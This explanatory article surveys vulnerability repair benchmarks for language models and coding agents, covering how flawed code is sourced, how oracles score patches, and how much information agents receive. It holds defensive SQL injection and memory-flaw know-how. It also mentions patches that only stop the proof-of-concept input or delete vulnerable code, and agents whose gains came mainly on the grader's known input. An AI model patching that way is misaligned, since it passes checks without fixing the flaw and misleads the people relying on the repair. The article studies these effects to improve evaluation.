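# Vulnerability repair tasks as a test of what language models know about security

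## What a vulnerability repair test asks of a model

A vulnerability repair test measures how well a language model can fix insecure software. Language models are artificial intelligence systems trained on large amounts of text and code, and they respond to requests by generating text or code. Researchers give the model code with a known security flaw and ask for a fix, then check whether the flaw is gone and the program still works. People use the results mainly to compare models as repair tools. They also treat the results as evidence of what a model knows about security, which is harder to justify.

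### The basic terms

A vulnerability is a flaw in software that lets someone make it do what its owners did not allow. The CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2024) limit the term to flaws with a security impact, such as giving an attacker wider access or making a service stop responding, which excludes ordinary bugs. A CVE is an entry in the programme's public catalogue for one specific vulnerability in one product. OpenSSF's *Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE)* (2025) distinguishes this from a CWE, which is a standard category of weakness, such as SQL injection or out-of-bounds write. The distinction matters for testing because researchers can write a small program of their own to cover a CWE, but to use a CVE they have to recover the real product as it stood before its developers fixed it.

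A patch is a code change meant to remove a flaw. A proof of concept, or PoC, is an input or small program that triggers the vulnerability, showing that it exists. The oracle, a term from software testing, is the rule or test that determines whether a patch counts as a success. An oracle can mistakenly pass a bad patch or fail a good one.

In early tests, a model received one piece of code and returned one answer. Newer tests mostly use agents, which are language models that can search files, edit code and run commands over many steps. The harness is the software around the model that supplies the task, tools and limits. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide from Claude's developer, Anthropic, distinguishes the harness that lets a model act from the one that runs and grades the test, and notes that an agent's score reflects the model and harness working together. Two research teams using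 different harnesses can therefore get different results from the same model.

### A login lookup and its repair

Suppose a website checks a login by searching its database for an account with the right name and the right scrambled password. Databases take such requests in a language called SQL, and a hurried programmer might assemble the request by joining pieces of text:

```python
query = "SELECT id FROM users WHERE name = '" + name + "' AND pass_hash = '" + pass_hash + "'"
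cursor.execute(query)
```

This works for most visitors. But the database receives the programmer's command and the name the visitor typed as a single string, with nothing to separate them. A visitor who types the right punctuation can end the name early, and the database will treat whatever follows as part of the command. MITRE's *CWE-89*, the official entry for this category of weakness, lists as one possible consequence that an attacker could log in as another user without knowing the password.

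The standard repair is a parameterised query:

```python
query = "SELECT id FROM users WHERE name = ? AND pass_hash = ?"
cursor.execute(query, (name, pass_hash))
```

The programmer now defines the command first, with question marks as placeholders, and passes the values separately. OWASP's *SQL Injection Prevention Cheat Sheet* explains that this lets the database distinguish code from data, whatever the visitor types.

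Some worse repairs look reasonable. A programmer could strip every apostrophe from the name before building the query. MITRE uses the surname O'Reilly to show that this may lower the risk of injection but leaves the program working with the wrong name. A customer called O'Reilly might then be unable to log in. A programmer could also reject only the input in the bug report and leave the joined strings alone, which would stop that PoC and very little else. A sensible oracle for this task would therefore try several hostile inputs and run regression tests, including a login as O'Reilly, to check that features that worked before the patch still work.

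### Four abilities that come apart

The login example involves at least four abilities. Asked how to prevent SQL injection, a model may be able to state the principle that queries should be parameterised. It may be able to find the flaw when shown the function and asked whether anything is wrong. It may be able to repair the function without locking out O'Reilly. And it may notice the flaw unasked, for example when a developer wants a "remember me" box added to the login page a few lines below the joined-string query. Security vigilance means noticing, avoiding or reporting flaws without being asked.

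Having one of these abilities does not guarantee the others. In *Broken by Default* (2026), for example, five models asked to review their own code identified 70 of the 89 flaws they had written. A repair test also measures finding if the testers withhold the flaw's location. It cannot directly measure vigilance, because the model learns from the request that there is a vulnerability to fix.

### Why researchers do not simply ask questions

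A quiz would take much less work than a repair test. CyberMetric, one of the security quizzes that *RedSage* (2026) describes, draws four-option questions from standards documents, books and research papers, and human experts have checked a 500-question version of it. Marking takes no judgement and the format scales easily. But the strongest models now get nearly everything right on many such tests, as *CyberCertBench* (2026) observes, so the scores do little to distinguish those models from one another.

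Saturation matters more because a high quiz score doesn't reliably mean secure code. In *SoK*, a review of research on secure code generation, Patir, Guo and colleagues (2026) asked four models 6,382 questions about secure-coding rules. Average scores ranged from about 86% to 97% depending on the rulebook. On a set of small programming tasks, with no extra security instructions, two of those models wrote working, secure code only 41% and 61% of the time. Across ten models, higher quiz scores tended to go with more secure code (a rank correlation of 0.71 on the small tasks), but they left a great deal of the variation unexplained.

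Repair tasks close part of that distance. To fix the login lookup, a model has to write the safe form in the right language, with the right database library, inside a function that other code depends on. It gets no credit for reciting the rule or applying only half of it. In *Open-Source Intelligence for Code Provenance* (2026), 16% of repairs removed the insecure pattern without adding the secure one. Repair tasks also have a practical advantage over asking a model to write a program from scratch, because the program already exists and testers know what it should do and where it goes wrong.

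A good repair is therefore fair evidence that a model can use a piece of security knowledge once someone has pointed it to a problem, provided that it did not remember the published fix. A failed repair is much harder to interpret. Patir and colleagues complain that a single pass-or-fail verdict does not distinguish between a model that never knew the principle, one that did not see that it applied, one that applied it partially, and one that broke the code by over-securing it. *VulnRepairEval* (2025) compared versions of the same base models with and without step-by-step "thinking" and found large differences in repair. The two versions presumably know much the same facts about security, so a good part of what the scores measured was the ability to work through a problem.

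### From single functions to whole repositories

*Examining Zero-Shot Vulnerability Repair with Large Language Models* (Pearce, Tan and colleagues, 2021) reported the first evaluation of general-purpose code models on this task. "Zero-shot" means that nobody had trained the models specifically to fix security flaws. The models were autocomplete systems, chiefly OpenAI's Codex, and their scores are now out of date. The researchers commented out the flawed function, added the warning from a code scanner, wrote "FIXED VERSION" underneath and had the model continue from there.

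One of their experiments used almost exactly the login flaw. They had Codex write a short function that removes an email address from a mailing-list database, kept 22 distinct versions that worked but built the query by joining strings, and generated thousands of attempted repairs. Of the valid programs that came back, 29.6% were working and safe. When Codex wrote the same function from scratch, 93.6% of its programs were free of the flaw. The two figures are not directly comparable, because the repair set consisted entirely of the models' own failures and the researchers used only one wording of the prompt. Still, Codex could produce the safe query, and a reader who saw only the 29.6% would have underestimated what it knew. For a memory flaw in a C program, 2.2% of valid repairs succeeded and only 4.4% of the programs written from scratch were safe, so in that case the knowledge was probably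 missing.

Pearce and colleagues also wrote seven flawed programs by hand, none longer than 49 lines, and each was repaired by at least one combination of model and prompt. The models did less well on real software. This test used 12 vulnerabilities from three open-source C libraries, and the models were told where the original developers had made their fix. A patched program had to pass the project's regression tests and survive the PoC while running under a sanitizer, a tool that stops a program and reports the error when it misuses memory. One passing patch was enough for a vulnerability to count as repaired, so the models "repaired" 8 of the 12, although only 982 of 19,600 patches passed. The researchers then read 37 passing patches, those in which the models had most confidence, and judged 23 of them unreasonable. They found no reasonable patch for two of the eight vulnerabilities.

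By 2024 researchers were measuring several of the abilities side by side. In *How Well Do Large Language Models Serve as End-to-End Secure Code Agents*, Gong, Gong and colleagues (2024) gave four models 121 Python tasks, each of which invited a particular weakness, and asked them only to complete the code. Scanners and human reviewers found that weakness in 76.2% of the results. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, both OpenAI models, then had to judge whether each program contained the weakness, which the prompt named and defined. They were right 43.6% and 74.6% of the time. A reviewer who answered "vulnerable" every time would have scored 76.2%, higher than either model. By the paper's own counts, at most 15 of GPT-4's 123 wrong verdicts were false alarms and the rest were missed flaws, although Gong and colleagues blame false alarms for the poor results.

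The repair prompt again named the weakness. GPT-3.5 fixed 33.2% of the vulnerable programs and GPT-4 fixed 59.6%. On the 67 tasks that a scanner could check, it sent failed attempts back for up to five rounds, and the rates rose to between 65.9% and 85.5%. Gong and colleagues argue from the single-attempt results that models write insecure code largely because they are unaware of the risk while concentrating on the requested feature, rather than because they are incapable of better. That is plausible for some of the failures, but GPT-4 fixed only 50 of the 91 flawed programs it had written itself. In the other 41 cases, even an explicit hint was not enough. The reviewers also looked only for the named weakness and did not test whether the repaired program still worked, so a patch that locked out a user named O'Reilly could have counted as a success.

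Both studies worked with small pieces of code. Several models that Pearce and colleagues used could handle only about 2,000 tokens (word fragments) at a time, including the prompt and the answer, so the researchers had to trim real source files to fit. Current agents work in the whole codebase. For each of its 213 tasks, *PatchBench* (2026) gives the agent a full repository, the tools to build it and a PoC, while *AgenticRepair* (2026) gives its agents a crash report and a short description of the bug. The agent can look up how other parts of the program use a function, try a patch and run the result, none of which Codex could do.

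Success rates from the two periods are not comparable, because the tasks became harder as the models improved. Wheeler writes in *Finding and Fixing Vulnerabilities Using AI*, a 2026 guide for developers, that current systems can be especially good at fixes confined to a few adjacent lines, once they are told what needs fixing, and are weakest at complex vulnerabilities. The best agent on *PatchBench* solved 59% of the tasks. The login lookup, with its two-line repair, is close to the easy end of the current tests.

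## Where the flawed code comes from

The flawed login lookup takes a minute to write, but a benchmark needs dozens or hundreds of seeded flaws, which are vulnerabilities that the testers put or left in the code at known locations. Each one also needs evidence that it is real and an agreed fix. Some researchers write small flawed programs, and others rebuild old vulnerabilities from real products. They can also plant new flaws in real software or alter known vulnerabilities. The choice affects how much a test costs and limits what testers can conclude from a high score.

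### Short programs written for the test

Planting a flaw takes the least work in a short program. The tester needs no old compiler or bug report, can choose any language and any CWE, and knows which line is wrong. Scoring can also be easy, because a text-pattern search can sometimes distinguish the safe form of the code from the unsafe one.

The drawback of short, hand-written programs is that no other code depends on them, so a repair that would break three other functions in a real product does no damage in a 40-line program. The models that Pearce and colleagues tested did better on their hand-written programs than on real software.

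Automation can produce many such programs, but it doesn't make them much more varied. *ARVO* (Mei, Del Castillo and colleagues, 2026) compares several machine-made collections. One, FormAI, has 112,000 flaws in programs that average 79 lines, and its 60-odd CWEs come from only nine broad categories. Another, LAVA, inserts flaws into existing, more complex software and keeps an input that reaches each one. It has 2,265 flaws in four programs. All are buffer overflows, in which a program writes past the end of the memory set aside for its data, so repairing each one tests much the same skill.

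### Rebuilding old vulnerabilities

Real flaws are plentiful, with around 40,000 vulnerabilities recorded in public catalogues in 2024. But catalogue entries exist to warn users, and they typically lack the input that triggers the flaw, a working copy of the old software and a verified fix, so researchers have to recover all of these. Mei and colleagues cite one team that spent more than 3,600 hours reproducing 368 vulnerabilities, or about ten hours each.

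Much of that time goes into getting old code to build. The image-processing program ImageMagick relies on 15 separate components, each with its own version history. If a researcher rolls back ImageMagick to the vulnerable version but leaves the components at today's versions, they will probably be incompatible. Download addresses in old build scripts also stop working when projects move to new hosts.

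ARVO, the collection that Mei and colleagues built, automates most of this work. It draws on OSS-Fuzz, a Google service that fuzzes more than 1,000 open-source projects, which means running each program on many machine-generated inputs to find ones that make it fail. OSS-Fuzz keeps the failing input, which serves as the PoC. ARVO restores the program and its components to the versions in use when the bug was found and builds them in a container, a package that holds a program and everything it needs to run. It checks that the PoC crashes the vulnerable version but not the fixed one. Then it searches the project's history for the earliest commit, or recorded code change, after which the crash stops. It does this by repeatedly testing a commit in the middle of the range and discarding the half that cannot contain the fix.

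In a trial on 100 randomly chosen reports, ARVO rebuilt 81 and OSS-Fuzz's own tool rebuilt 37. The whole collection has 6,138 vulnerabilities from 311 projects. Rebuilding it from scratch takes about four weeks on a 192-core server, but the human work takes only a few hours a season, mostly to replace dead links. Only 221 of the vulnerabilities have a known CVE, so "historical CVEs", a common label for such test material, fits ARVO badly. Most are flaws that a fuzzer found and that never received a CVE, or have one that nobody has matched to them. The fixes are usually small, with a median of six lines added and two removed.

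For *SEC-bench*, Lee, Zhang and colleagues (2025) started instead from published vulnerability records, where the reports are messier and often lack a usable PoC. They collected 38,201 records of flaws in open-source software and narrowed them to 898 candidates in C and C++ with adequate documentation and a sanitizer report. One language-model agent then built the project, a second found or wrote a working PoC, and a third assembled a patch, while a manager agent checked each stage and sent poor work back. The three stages succeeded in 82%, 39% and 69% of the cases that reached them, which left 200 verified vulnerabilities.

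The agents cost an average of $0.87 per case, not counting the inspection that followed. Two of the researchers, each with more than five years in security engineering, checked all the verified cases. They deleted ready-made fixes from the bug reports because an agent could have copied them, and corrected 17 cases in which the patch did not apply or did not stop the crash.

The 200 remaining flaws are far from a random sample of the 898. Only 2 of the 48 candidates written in PHP remained, and five projects supply 132 of the 200. The main obstacle was finding a working PoC, and a flaw that is hard to trigger may well be hard to understand and repair too. Other collections shrink for similar reasons. *NICE* (2026) starts with 841 recent CVEs and sets aside 46 for early trials. Requiring a Linux program and a public PoC reduced the other 795 to 442.

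### When the recorded fix is wrong

A rebuilt vulnerability also needs a reference patch, the fix that the benchmark treats as correct. This is usually the developers' own fix, but finding it is error-prone. Mei and colleagues cite a manual check of three widely used collections, which found that 60%, 51.7% and 25% of the labels were correct.

Running the PoC before and after the supposed fix catches many of these errors, but not all. A crash may stop for reasons unrelated to the flaw, such as a change to a compiler setting or to the small program that feeds inputs to the code under test. *PatchBench* gives an example from ARVO involving the graphics library Skia. The commit that ARVO had recorded as the fix changed how the fuzzer's input was interpreted, so the old PoC stopped working while the overflow remained.

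OSS-Fuzz's own records sometimes misidentify fixes. In one case, OSS-Fuzz listed a commit that had only edited a README file as the repair for a memory overflow. Using ARVO, Mei and colleagues traced the actual repair to a commit made nearly two years later. They also found more than 300 vulnerabilities that OSS-Fuzz had marked as fixed but whose proof-of-concept inputs still crashed the newest version of the software.

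Mei and colleagues estimated that 89.4% of ARVO's fix labels are accurate, by comparing ARVO with a rival collection and inspecting 300 cases by hand. ARVO's label was correct 97% of the time when the two collections named the same commit, but only 63% of the time when they disagreed. The estimate may be somewhat generous because it rests on the 2,219 vulnerabilities that appear in both collections, which average 0.83 dependencies (other components that the program needs), against 4.05 for ARVO as a whole. Projects with many dependencies, where tracing a fix is presumably harder, are therefore under-represented.

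SEC-bench has a different weakness in that a language model may have written some of the reference patches, because the agent wrote its own patch when it could find no official fix that worked. Lee and colleagues' inspection was meant to catch bad examples, including patches that merely deleted the vulnerable code.

The effect of a wrong reference patch depends on the oracle. If the oracle only reruns the PoC, a good repair can still pass. If it compares the model's program with the reference version, a good repair can fail because the reference is wrong.

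### Flaws that experts plant in real software

Old vulnerabilities have public fixes, which a model may have read during training. One way to avoid this problem is to put new flaws into real software. The best-known example is the AI Cyber Challenge, a competition that the US defence research agency DARPA ran from 2023 to 2025. Teams built systems that had to find and patch vulnerabilities without human help. The organisers copied real open-source projects and inserted flaws into the copies, according to DARPA's programme manager, Andrew Carney.

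DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025) gives the number of synthetic flaws in the final as 63, corrected from an earlier 70. Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026), in *SoK: DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge (AIxCC)*, report that 40 were in C and 23 in Java, and that together they covered 34 CWEs. The projects ranged from 16,000 to 4.9 million lines of code. According to Zhang and colleagues, the organisers wrote most of the flaws by hand, inspired by old vulnerabilities, but a few were real, previously unknown flaws that turned up during preparation of the challenges. *PatchBench* slightly overstates this by describing all 63 as manually written.

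Accounts differ somewhat on how realistic the flaws were. *Buckle up, Buttercup, AIxCC's scored round is underway* (2025), a post by the security firm Trail of Bits, whose system finished second, says that they were often historic vulnerabilities put back into the code. *AIxCC curl details* (2025), by Daniel Stenberg, who leads the development of the file-transfer tool curl, describes flaws that the organisers placed inside newly invented curl features, including support for a protocol called "totallyfineprotocl". Stenberg thought these flaws "rather straight forward" but had not looked much at the other projects. Stenberg had heard that the general plan was to reinsert old vulnerabilities, and did not know why the organisers had not done so for curl.

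Projects in the final other than curl also seem to have had easy flaws. Some of the planted flaws were artificial backdoors labelled with the word "flag", and the repair was to delete them. Zhang and colleagues tried a minimal repair agent, using a model from early 2025, on all 63 flaws. It produced sound patches for 31, and Claude Code, Anthropic's general coding agent, did so for 33. But neither agent, nor any team in the final, could repair seven of the Java flaws, four of which were infinite loops.

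No source gives a price per flaw, though Zhang and colleagues mention two years of work and more than 100 collaborating organisations. The benefit is also temporary. DARPA promised to publish the challenges after the competition, which helps researchers but means that later models may train on them.

Testers who plant a flaw know where it is, but the code may also contain flaws they don't know about. In August 2025 DARPA reported that the teams had found 18 real vulnerabilities that nobody had planted, and Zhang and colleagues later counted 25. Woeste writes in *Hack to the Future* that engineers reproduced all 27 candidate issues sent to them after the competition, although some did not count as security problems under the projects' own rules. Unplanted flaws matter little when a test gives the model a PoC for one specific flaw. But when the model has to find the flaw itself, a grader working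 only from the list of planted flaws could mistake a correct discovery for a false alarm.

### Artificial variants of known vulnerabilities

Software can also generate variants of a known vulnerability. In *Evaluating LLMs for One-Shot Patching of Real and Artificial Vulnerabilities*, Garg, Degiovanni and colleagues (2025) tested whether models patch these variants as well as the originals, using 15 real vulnerabilities in Java projects and 41 artificial counterparts.

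The variants came from earlier work by some of the same researchers. They used CodeBERT, a small language model trained on source code, to make thousands of changes to the repaired code, then ran the tests that reveal the original vulnerability. About 4% of the changes made those tests fail in the same way as the original flaw, with the same error message, and the new study used only those variants.

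One of the originals is a path traversal flaw, which lets a request reach folders that should be off limits. The developers fixed it by checking the finished web address before using it. The variant keeps this check but applies it to the wrong piece of text. Both versions fail the tests in the same way, but instead of spotting a missing safeguard, a reader of the variant has to notice that a normal-looking one does not work.

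Garg and colleagues gave each of 14 models the vulnerable function and nothing else from the project. The models included versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, Llama, Mistral and DeepSeek, all well behind current systems. Each model was told that the function contained a vulnerability, but not which one, and had one attempt to fix it. A patch passed if the project compiled and the vulnerability tests no longer failed.

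| Result | Real vulnerabilities | Artificial variants |
|---|---:|---:|
| Repaired by at least one model | 8 of 15 (53%) | 10 of 41 (24%) |
| Best single model | 7 of 15 (47%) | 8 of 41 (20%) |
| Successful attempts, all 14 models pooled | 33% | 7.5% |

Every model did worse on the variants, and Garg and colleagues conclude that models struggle to generalise beyond vulnerability patterns they have been exposed to before. That may be right, but the comparison is skewed by three of the 15 vulnerabilities, which account for 23 of the 41 variants. No model repaired any of the three in its original form either. Fully repairing one of them also required updating a library, a change outside the function that the models were given.

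Without those three families, the models between them repaired 8 of 12 originals (67%) and 10 of 18 variants (56%), so most of the headline gap comes from a few difficult vulnerabilities with many variants. A gap remains in the pooled attempts, with 42% succeeding on the originals and 17% on the variants. Models may have memorized the public fixes, or a broken safeguard may be harder for them to spot than a missing one. The study can't distinguish between these explanations, and 12 originals are too few to justify much confidence in either.

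### How PatchBench builds its tasks

*PatchBench* is designed to keep the realism of old vulnerabilities while making their published fixes less useful to a model. Its 213 tasks come from ARVO and cover 32 C and C++ projects and 16 CWEs. Building them takes seven steps, several of which involve manual work.

The researchers first locate the developers' fix and list the functions it changed. If the fix instead changed a shared definition, such as a data structure, they look for functions that use that definition while the program processes the PoC. They treat these functions, called patch sites, as the approximate location of the cause.

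The next step measures how far the patch sites are from the crash. When a program fails, a sanitizer reports the call stack, the chain of functions that were running at that moment, each having called the next. The researchers record this stack and also the one from the moment when the program first reached a patch site. If $F_c$ is the set of functions in the crash stack and $F_p$ the set in the earlier one, the trace overlap is

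$$\rho = \frac{|F_p \cap F_c|}{|F_p \cup F_c|}$$

that is, the number of functions in both stacks divided by the number in either.

Suppose an image viewer accepts a wrong height in `read_header` and crashes later in `copy_row`. The earlier stack might contain `main`, `load` and `read_header`, and the crash stack `main`, `load`, `draw` and `copy_row`. The stacks share two of their five distinct functions, so the overlap is 0.4.

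In the third step, *PatchBench* keeps only vulnerabilities whose patch sites lie outside the crash stack and whose overlap is at most one half. The image viewer's vulnerability would qualify. If the developers had fixed it in `draw`, it would be excluded regardless of the overlap, because an agent could have found where to make the fix by reading the crash report.

In ARVO, Mei and colleagues found that 54% of distinct patches change a function in the crash stack, so requiring patches to lie outside the stack would by itself remove roughly half of such a collection. The remaining tasks are good for testing whether an agent can trace a crash to its cause, but they exclude a large and ordinary part of repair work.

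In the fourth step, the researchers move each vulnerability into a newer version of its project. They reverse the developers' patch to get a code change that reintroduces the flaw, then search the project's history for the newest version where this change works. A version qualifies if the altered program compiles, the PoC causes the same sanitizer error, and the developers' patch stops the crash. The search moves to newer versions when one qualifies and to older versions when one doesn't. Because the surrounding lines may have changed over the years, the matching tool gradually reduces how many of them must match, but it still requires a single possible location. The researchers discard vulnerabilities that fit no newer version.

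This step often fails because code changes over time. In a similar effort, Mei and colleagues tried to put 177 old vulnerabilities back into one version of GhostPDL, a document-rendering project, and only 45 worked. In 63 of the failures another flaw crashed the program first, in 42 the PoC no longer triggered the vulnerability, and in 27 the reversed patch did not apply cleanly. *PatchBench* moves vulnerabilities one at a time and can choose a different version for each, which should reduce the first problem but not remove the other two.

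The old patch might still work word for word even in a newer version, so the fifth step rewrites the code around the flaw. One tool renames variables, rewrites loops, swaps blocks of code and operands, and inserts confusing extra code. Another makes a larger change to each affected piece of code, such as moving a condition into its own function. The changes are meant to preserve the program's behaviour, and the researchers repair by hand any that don't. An agent that recalls the published fix must now at least adapt it. The rewritten code is somewhat less realistic, because nobody working on the project wrote it in quite this form and maintainers don't normally face deliberately confusing additions.

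The researchers then check the reference patch by hand. They start from the developers' fix, rewritten to match the new surrounding code, and work out what causes the vulnerability. If the fix does not address the cause, as in the Skia case, they discard the task. More often the fix is sound but includes unrelated changes, such as tidying elsewhere in the file, which they remove. This check addresses wrong labels more directly than anything in the other collections, but it depends on the researchers understanding 213 flaws in 32 projects that other people wrote.

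Finally, they keep only tasks that their scoring method can handle. The project needs a working fuzzer and a set of tests that compiles for both the vulnerable and the repaired version, and the repaired version has to pass at least one of those tests. That last requirement is modest, since a single passing test may be very little evidence that the code near the patch works.

### The vulnerabilities that do not crash

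ARVO, SEC-bench and *PatchBench* all rely on sanitizers to confirm flaws, and all three cover only C and C++. Sanitizers suit memory errors, but the login lookup could never enter these collections. When an attacker exploits it, the database returns a result normally, and the program lets in the wrong person and keeps running. Mei and colleagues report that ARVO excludes logic flaws and many race conditions, in which the outcome depends on the timing of events.

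Counting CWEs can overstate the variety of flaws in a benchmark. *PatchBench* covers 16 CWEs, but a buffer overflow and an out-of-bounds read are closely related, and repairing either often means correcting a size or an index. The AI Cyber Challenge covered a wider range of flaws, with path traversal and command injection as well as memory errors.

The 15 Java vulnerabilities that Garg and colleagues used are more varied, given how few there are. They include injection, cross-site scripting and faulty access control, and only a few involve a program that hangs. They come from Vul4J, a collection that uses tests instead of a sanitizer. The tests fail on the vulnerable version and pass on the repaired one. Where a project had no such test, Vul4J's developers wrote one by following the steps in the CVE report. The current version has 27 reproducible vulnerabilities, compared with 6,138 in ARVO.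 To test a model on SQL injection in a real application, someone likewise has to decide what counts as a successful attack and write a test that detects it.

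## What the model is told and what it must find for itself

Testers who plant a flaw in a program know which function is wrong, what the mistake is and usually an input that exposes it, and they must decide how much of this to tell the model. A model that is told everything only has to write the repair, while one that is told nothing must first find the flaw. Researchers call both tasks vulnerability repair, although the same agent can succeed four times as often with this information as without it.

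### A ladder of information

The login lookup, which joins a visitor's text to a database command, shows the range:

| What the model receives | In the login example | What it still has to work out |
|---|---|---|
| The flawed function and a description of the flaw | The lookup function and a note that it allows SQL injection | The repair |
| An advisory | The whole application and the published notice about the flaw | The repair, and often the exact place |
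| A symptom | The whole application and a report that strangers can log in as other users | The place, the mistake and the repair |
| A location | The whole application and the name of the lookup function | The mistake and the repair |
| Nothing specific | The whole application and a request to check its security | Everything |

Some advisories name the file and the function, and others are only a sentence or two long. How much a symptom helps without a location depends on the program. Only a few files in a web application deal with logging in, so a complaint about logins narrows the search. In a large C library, a bug that makes the program crash on some image could be almost anywhere.

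*PatchBench* leaves out flaws that a crash report would help an agent find, because the report gives a symptom and part of the location.

*CWE-bench* (Gonzalez-Pumariega, Jagannath and colleagues, 2026) lists the information that eight recent repair benchmarks give the agent. One gives the CVE with hints about the file and line, two give a written description or bug report, and *PatchBench* gives a PoC and a sanitizer report. Another gives no information about the flaw. The headline scores from these benchmarks therefore measure performance on different tasks.

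### Removing the location or the description

*PATCHEVAL* (Wei, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) measured how much some of this information helps, using 230 CVEs in Go, JavaScript and Python projects. In the easier scenario, the model receives the vulnerable function, the CVE and CWE details, and an example of an earlier vulnerability of the same kind. In the harder, end-to-end scenario, an agent receives the repository and a description of the vulnerability and has to find the function itself.

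Wei and colleagues ran three agents in both scenarios, all using Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Without the function, SWE-Agent's repairs fell from 53 to 32, Claude Code's from 43 to 29 and OpenHands's from 49 to 43. They also tried the reverse, supplying the function but leaving out the CVE and CWE details and the example. SWE-Agent then repaired 30, Claude Code 37 and OpenHands 48. Leaving out this description meant 23 fewer repairs for SWE-Agent but only one fewer for OpenHands, even though both used the same model. Both agents could read the rest of the repository, so access to the surrounding code does not explain the difference.

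For three models that already had the function, pointing to the exact lines raised the average number of repairs from 46.3 to 54.3, while pointing to the wrong lines lowered it to 42.7.

Feedback had the largest effect. Wei and colleagues showed agents their compiler errors and failed PoC tests and let them try again, for up to five rounds. In the harder scenario, SWE-Agent went from 32 repairs to 87 and OpenHands from 43 to 82. Some of that gain comes from having more attempts. Even so, both agents did much better with feedback and no location than with the location and a single attempt.

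### Symptoms and locations in CVE-Bench

Wei and colleagues always gave their agents either the function or a description of the flaw. In *I Tested Whether AI Can Fix Security Vulnerabilities. Well, It's Complicated*, Gatti Pinheiro (2026) went further with CVE-Bench, a small benchmark of 20 recent CVEs from 18 Python projects. In the "advisory" condition, the agent received the published advisory. In "diagnose", it received a report of what an attacker could do, with no file or function name. In "locate", it received the file and function name and at most a hint of what was wrong.

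The agents could read, search and edit files and run Python tests, but they had no general command line and had to finish within 20 turns. A repair succeeded if it passed hidden security tests and the project's own regression tests. Five models, three from OpenAI and two from the coding company Poolside, each made one attempt at every task in every condition.

| Model | Advisory | Diagnose (symptom) | Locate (location) |
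|---|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-5.5 | 12 of 20 | 8 of 20 | 10 of 20 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 10 of 20 | 10 of 20 | 6 of 20 |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 10 of 20 | 11 of 20 | 8 of 20 |
| Laguna M.1 | 9 of 20 | 4 of 20 | 6 of 20 |
| Laguna XS.2 | 8 of 20 | 6 of 20 | 6 of 20 |
| All models | 49 of 100 | 39 of 100 | 36 of 100 |

Every model did worse with only a location than with the full advisory. Gatti Pinheiro warns that the differences between conditions are within the noise for each model, and the pooled figures come from the same 20 vulnerabilities. The post names GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4 nano as the models that lost least, at two repairs each, but Laguna XS.2 also lost only two.

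Gatti Pinheiro regards "locate" as the most revealing condition, because the model has to recognise dangerous code without a description of the danger, and concludes that this ability is mostly missing. Repeating that conclusion is risky, because the records of individual runs show that a failure can have other causes. Given only the location of an SQL injection flaw in Glances, a system-monitoring tool, both Laguna models diagnosed it by their second turn and repaired it. No OpenAI model succeeded. GPT-5.5 read the right file first and settled on the right function, but then spent 17 turns searching libraries and test files before it started editing. It ran out of turns partway through the edit, so its failure is weak evidence that it could not recognise SQL injection.

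Finding the right file from a symptom did not guarantee a correct diagnosis either. JupyterHub, which gives groups of users shared access to programming notebooks, had an overly broad exemption in its protection against requests that other websites forge in a user's name. Working from the symptom, GPT-5.4 mini found the right file but tightened the wrong exemption. Its patch passed every regression test but did not fix the vulnerability.

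### Help that says nothing about the flaw

Changing the prompt can change a model's score without revealing anything about the vulnerability. In *On the Reliability of LLM-Based Vulnerability Patching Benchmarks*, Le, Shi and Xing (2026) showed this with 112 old bugs from 84 projects in C/C++, Go and Rust. They kept the bugs, the harness and the model (Claude Sonnet 4) the same and changed one part of the prompt at a time.

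In one experiment, they added the scripts for building the project and running its regression tests. In another, which included those scripts throughout, they added the PoC. They counted how many patches stopped the PoC and how many passed the tests that the maintainers had added with their own fix.

| Information added | Bugs | PoC pass rate | Developer's-test pass rate |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Build instructions, C/C++ | 25 | 72.0% to 92.0% | 28.0% to 36.0% |
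| Build instructions, Go | 62 | 72.6% to 69.4% | 40.3% to 41.9% |
| Build instructions, Rust | 25 | 80.0% to 84.0% | 56.0% to 56.0% |
| Readable PoC, Go | 62 | 69.4% to 95.2% | 41.9% to 48.4% |
| Binary PoC, C/C++ | 25 | 92.0% to 92.0% | 36.0% to 36.0% |

Le and colleagues attribute the effect of build instructions to differences between the languages. Nearly all Go and Rust projects build with their language's standard commands, which an agent can guess. C and C++ projects use several build systems, and many have their own scripts. An agent that cannot work out how to build the program cannot test its patch, however well it understands the flaw. The explanation is convincing, but the 20-point rise amounts to five bugs, and the researchers ran each condition only once.

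How much an agent could learn from a PoC depended on its form. A Go PoC in this collection is a short program that calls the flawed code, so an agent reading it learns which function is involved and how a caller uses it. The C/C++ PoCs were mostly opaque data files, and the agent received only the path to the file. Such a file proves that a crash is possible but gives little information about the cause. The C/C++ bug descriptions already included a sanitizer report showing where the program had crashed.

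The comparison does not fully isolate the effect of the PoC's form, because Le and colleagues never gave an agent the same bug with each form of PoC. The C/C++ pass rate also could not have risen much, since 23 of the 25 patches already stopped the PoC. Only nine patches passed the developer's test, so that rate could have risen much more, but it did not change either.

In Go, the readable PoC led to 16 more patches that stopped the PoC but only four more that passed the developer's tests. The agent had seen the input that the grader would use, and most of the improvement was on that input. Build instructions had a similar but smaller effect in C/C++, where five more patches stopped the PoC and two more passed the developer's tests. On a benchmark that only reruns the PoC, both changes would have looked like large gains in repair ability.

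Le and colleagues also surveyed 13 benchmarks and datasets. None documents or controls the form of its PoCs, and none tests how much build instructions affect its scores. They recommend publishing the exact prompt and list of tools, and reporting results with and without any PoC or build script the agent receives.

### Finding compared with fixing

Researchers can compare finding flaws with fixing them by setting both tasks on the same systems. *BountyBench* (Zhang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) uses 25 real systems with 40 vulnerabilities for which companies had paid bug bounties, rewards to outsiders who report security flaws. In the Patch task, the agent receives details of one vulnerability and has to remove it. In the Detect task, it receives the system and any login details it needs, but no information about the flaw. Each agent had up to three attempts.

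OpenAI's o3 model, running in the company's Codex coding tool, patched 90% of the vulnerabilities and detected 12.5%. Claude Code patched 87.5% and detected 5%. The harness also mattered, since o3 patched only 35% and detected none when it ran in a simpler agent that the researchers built.

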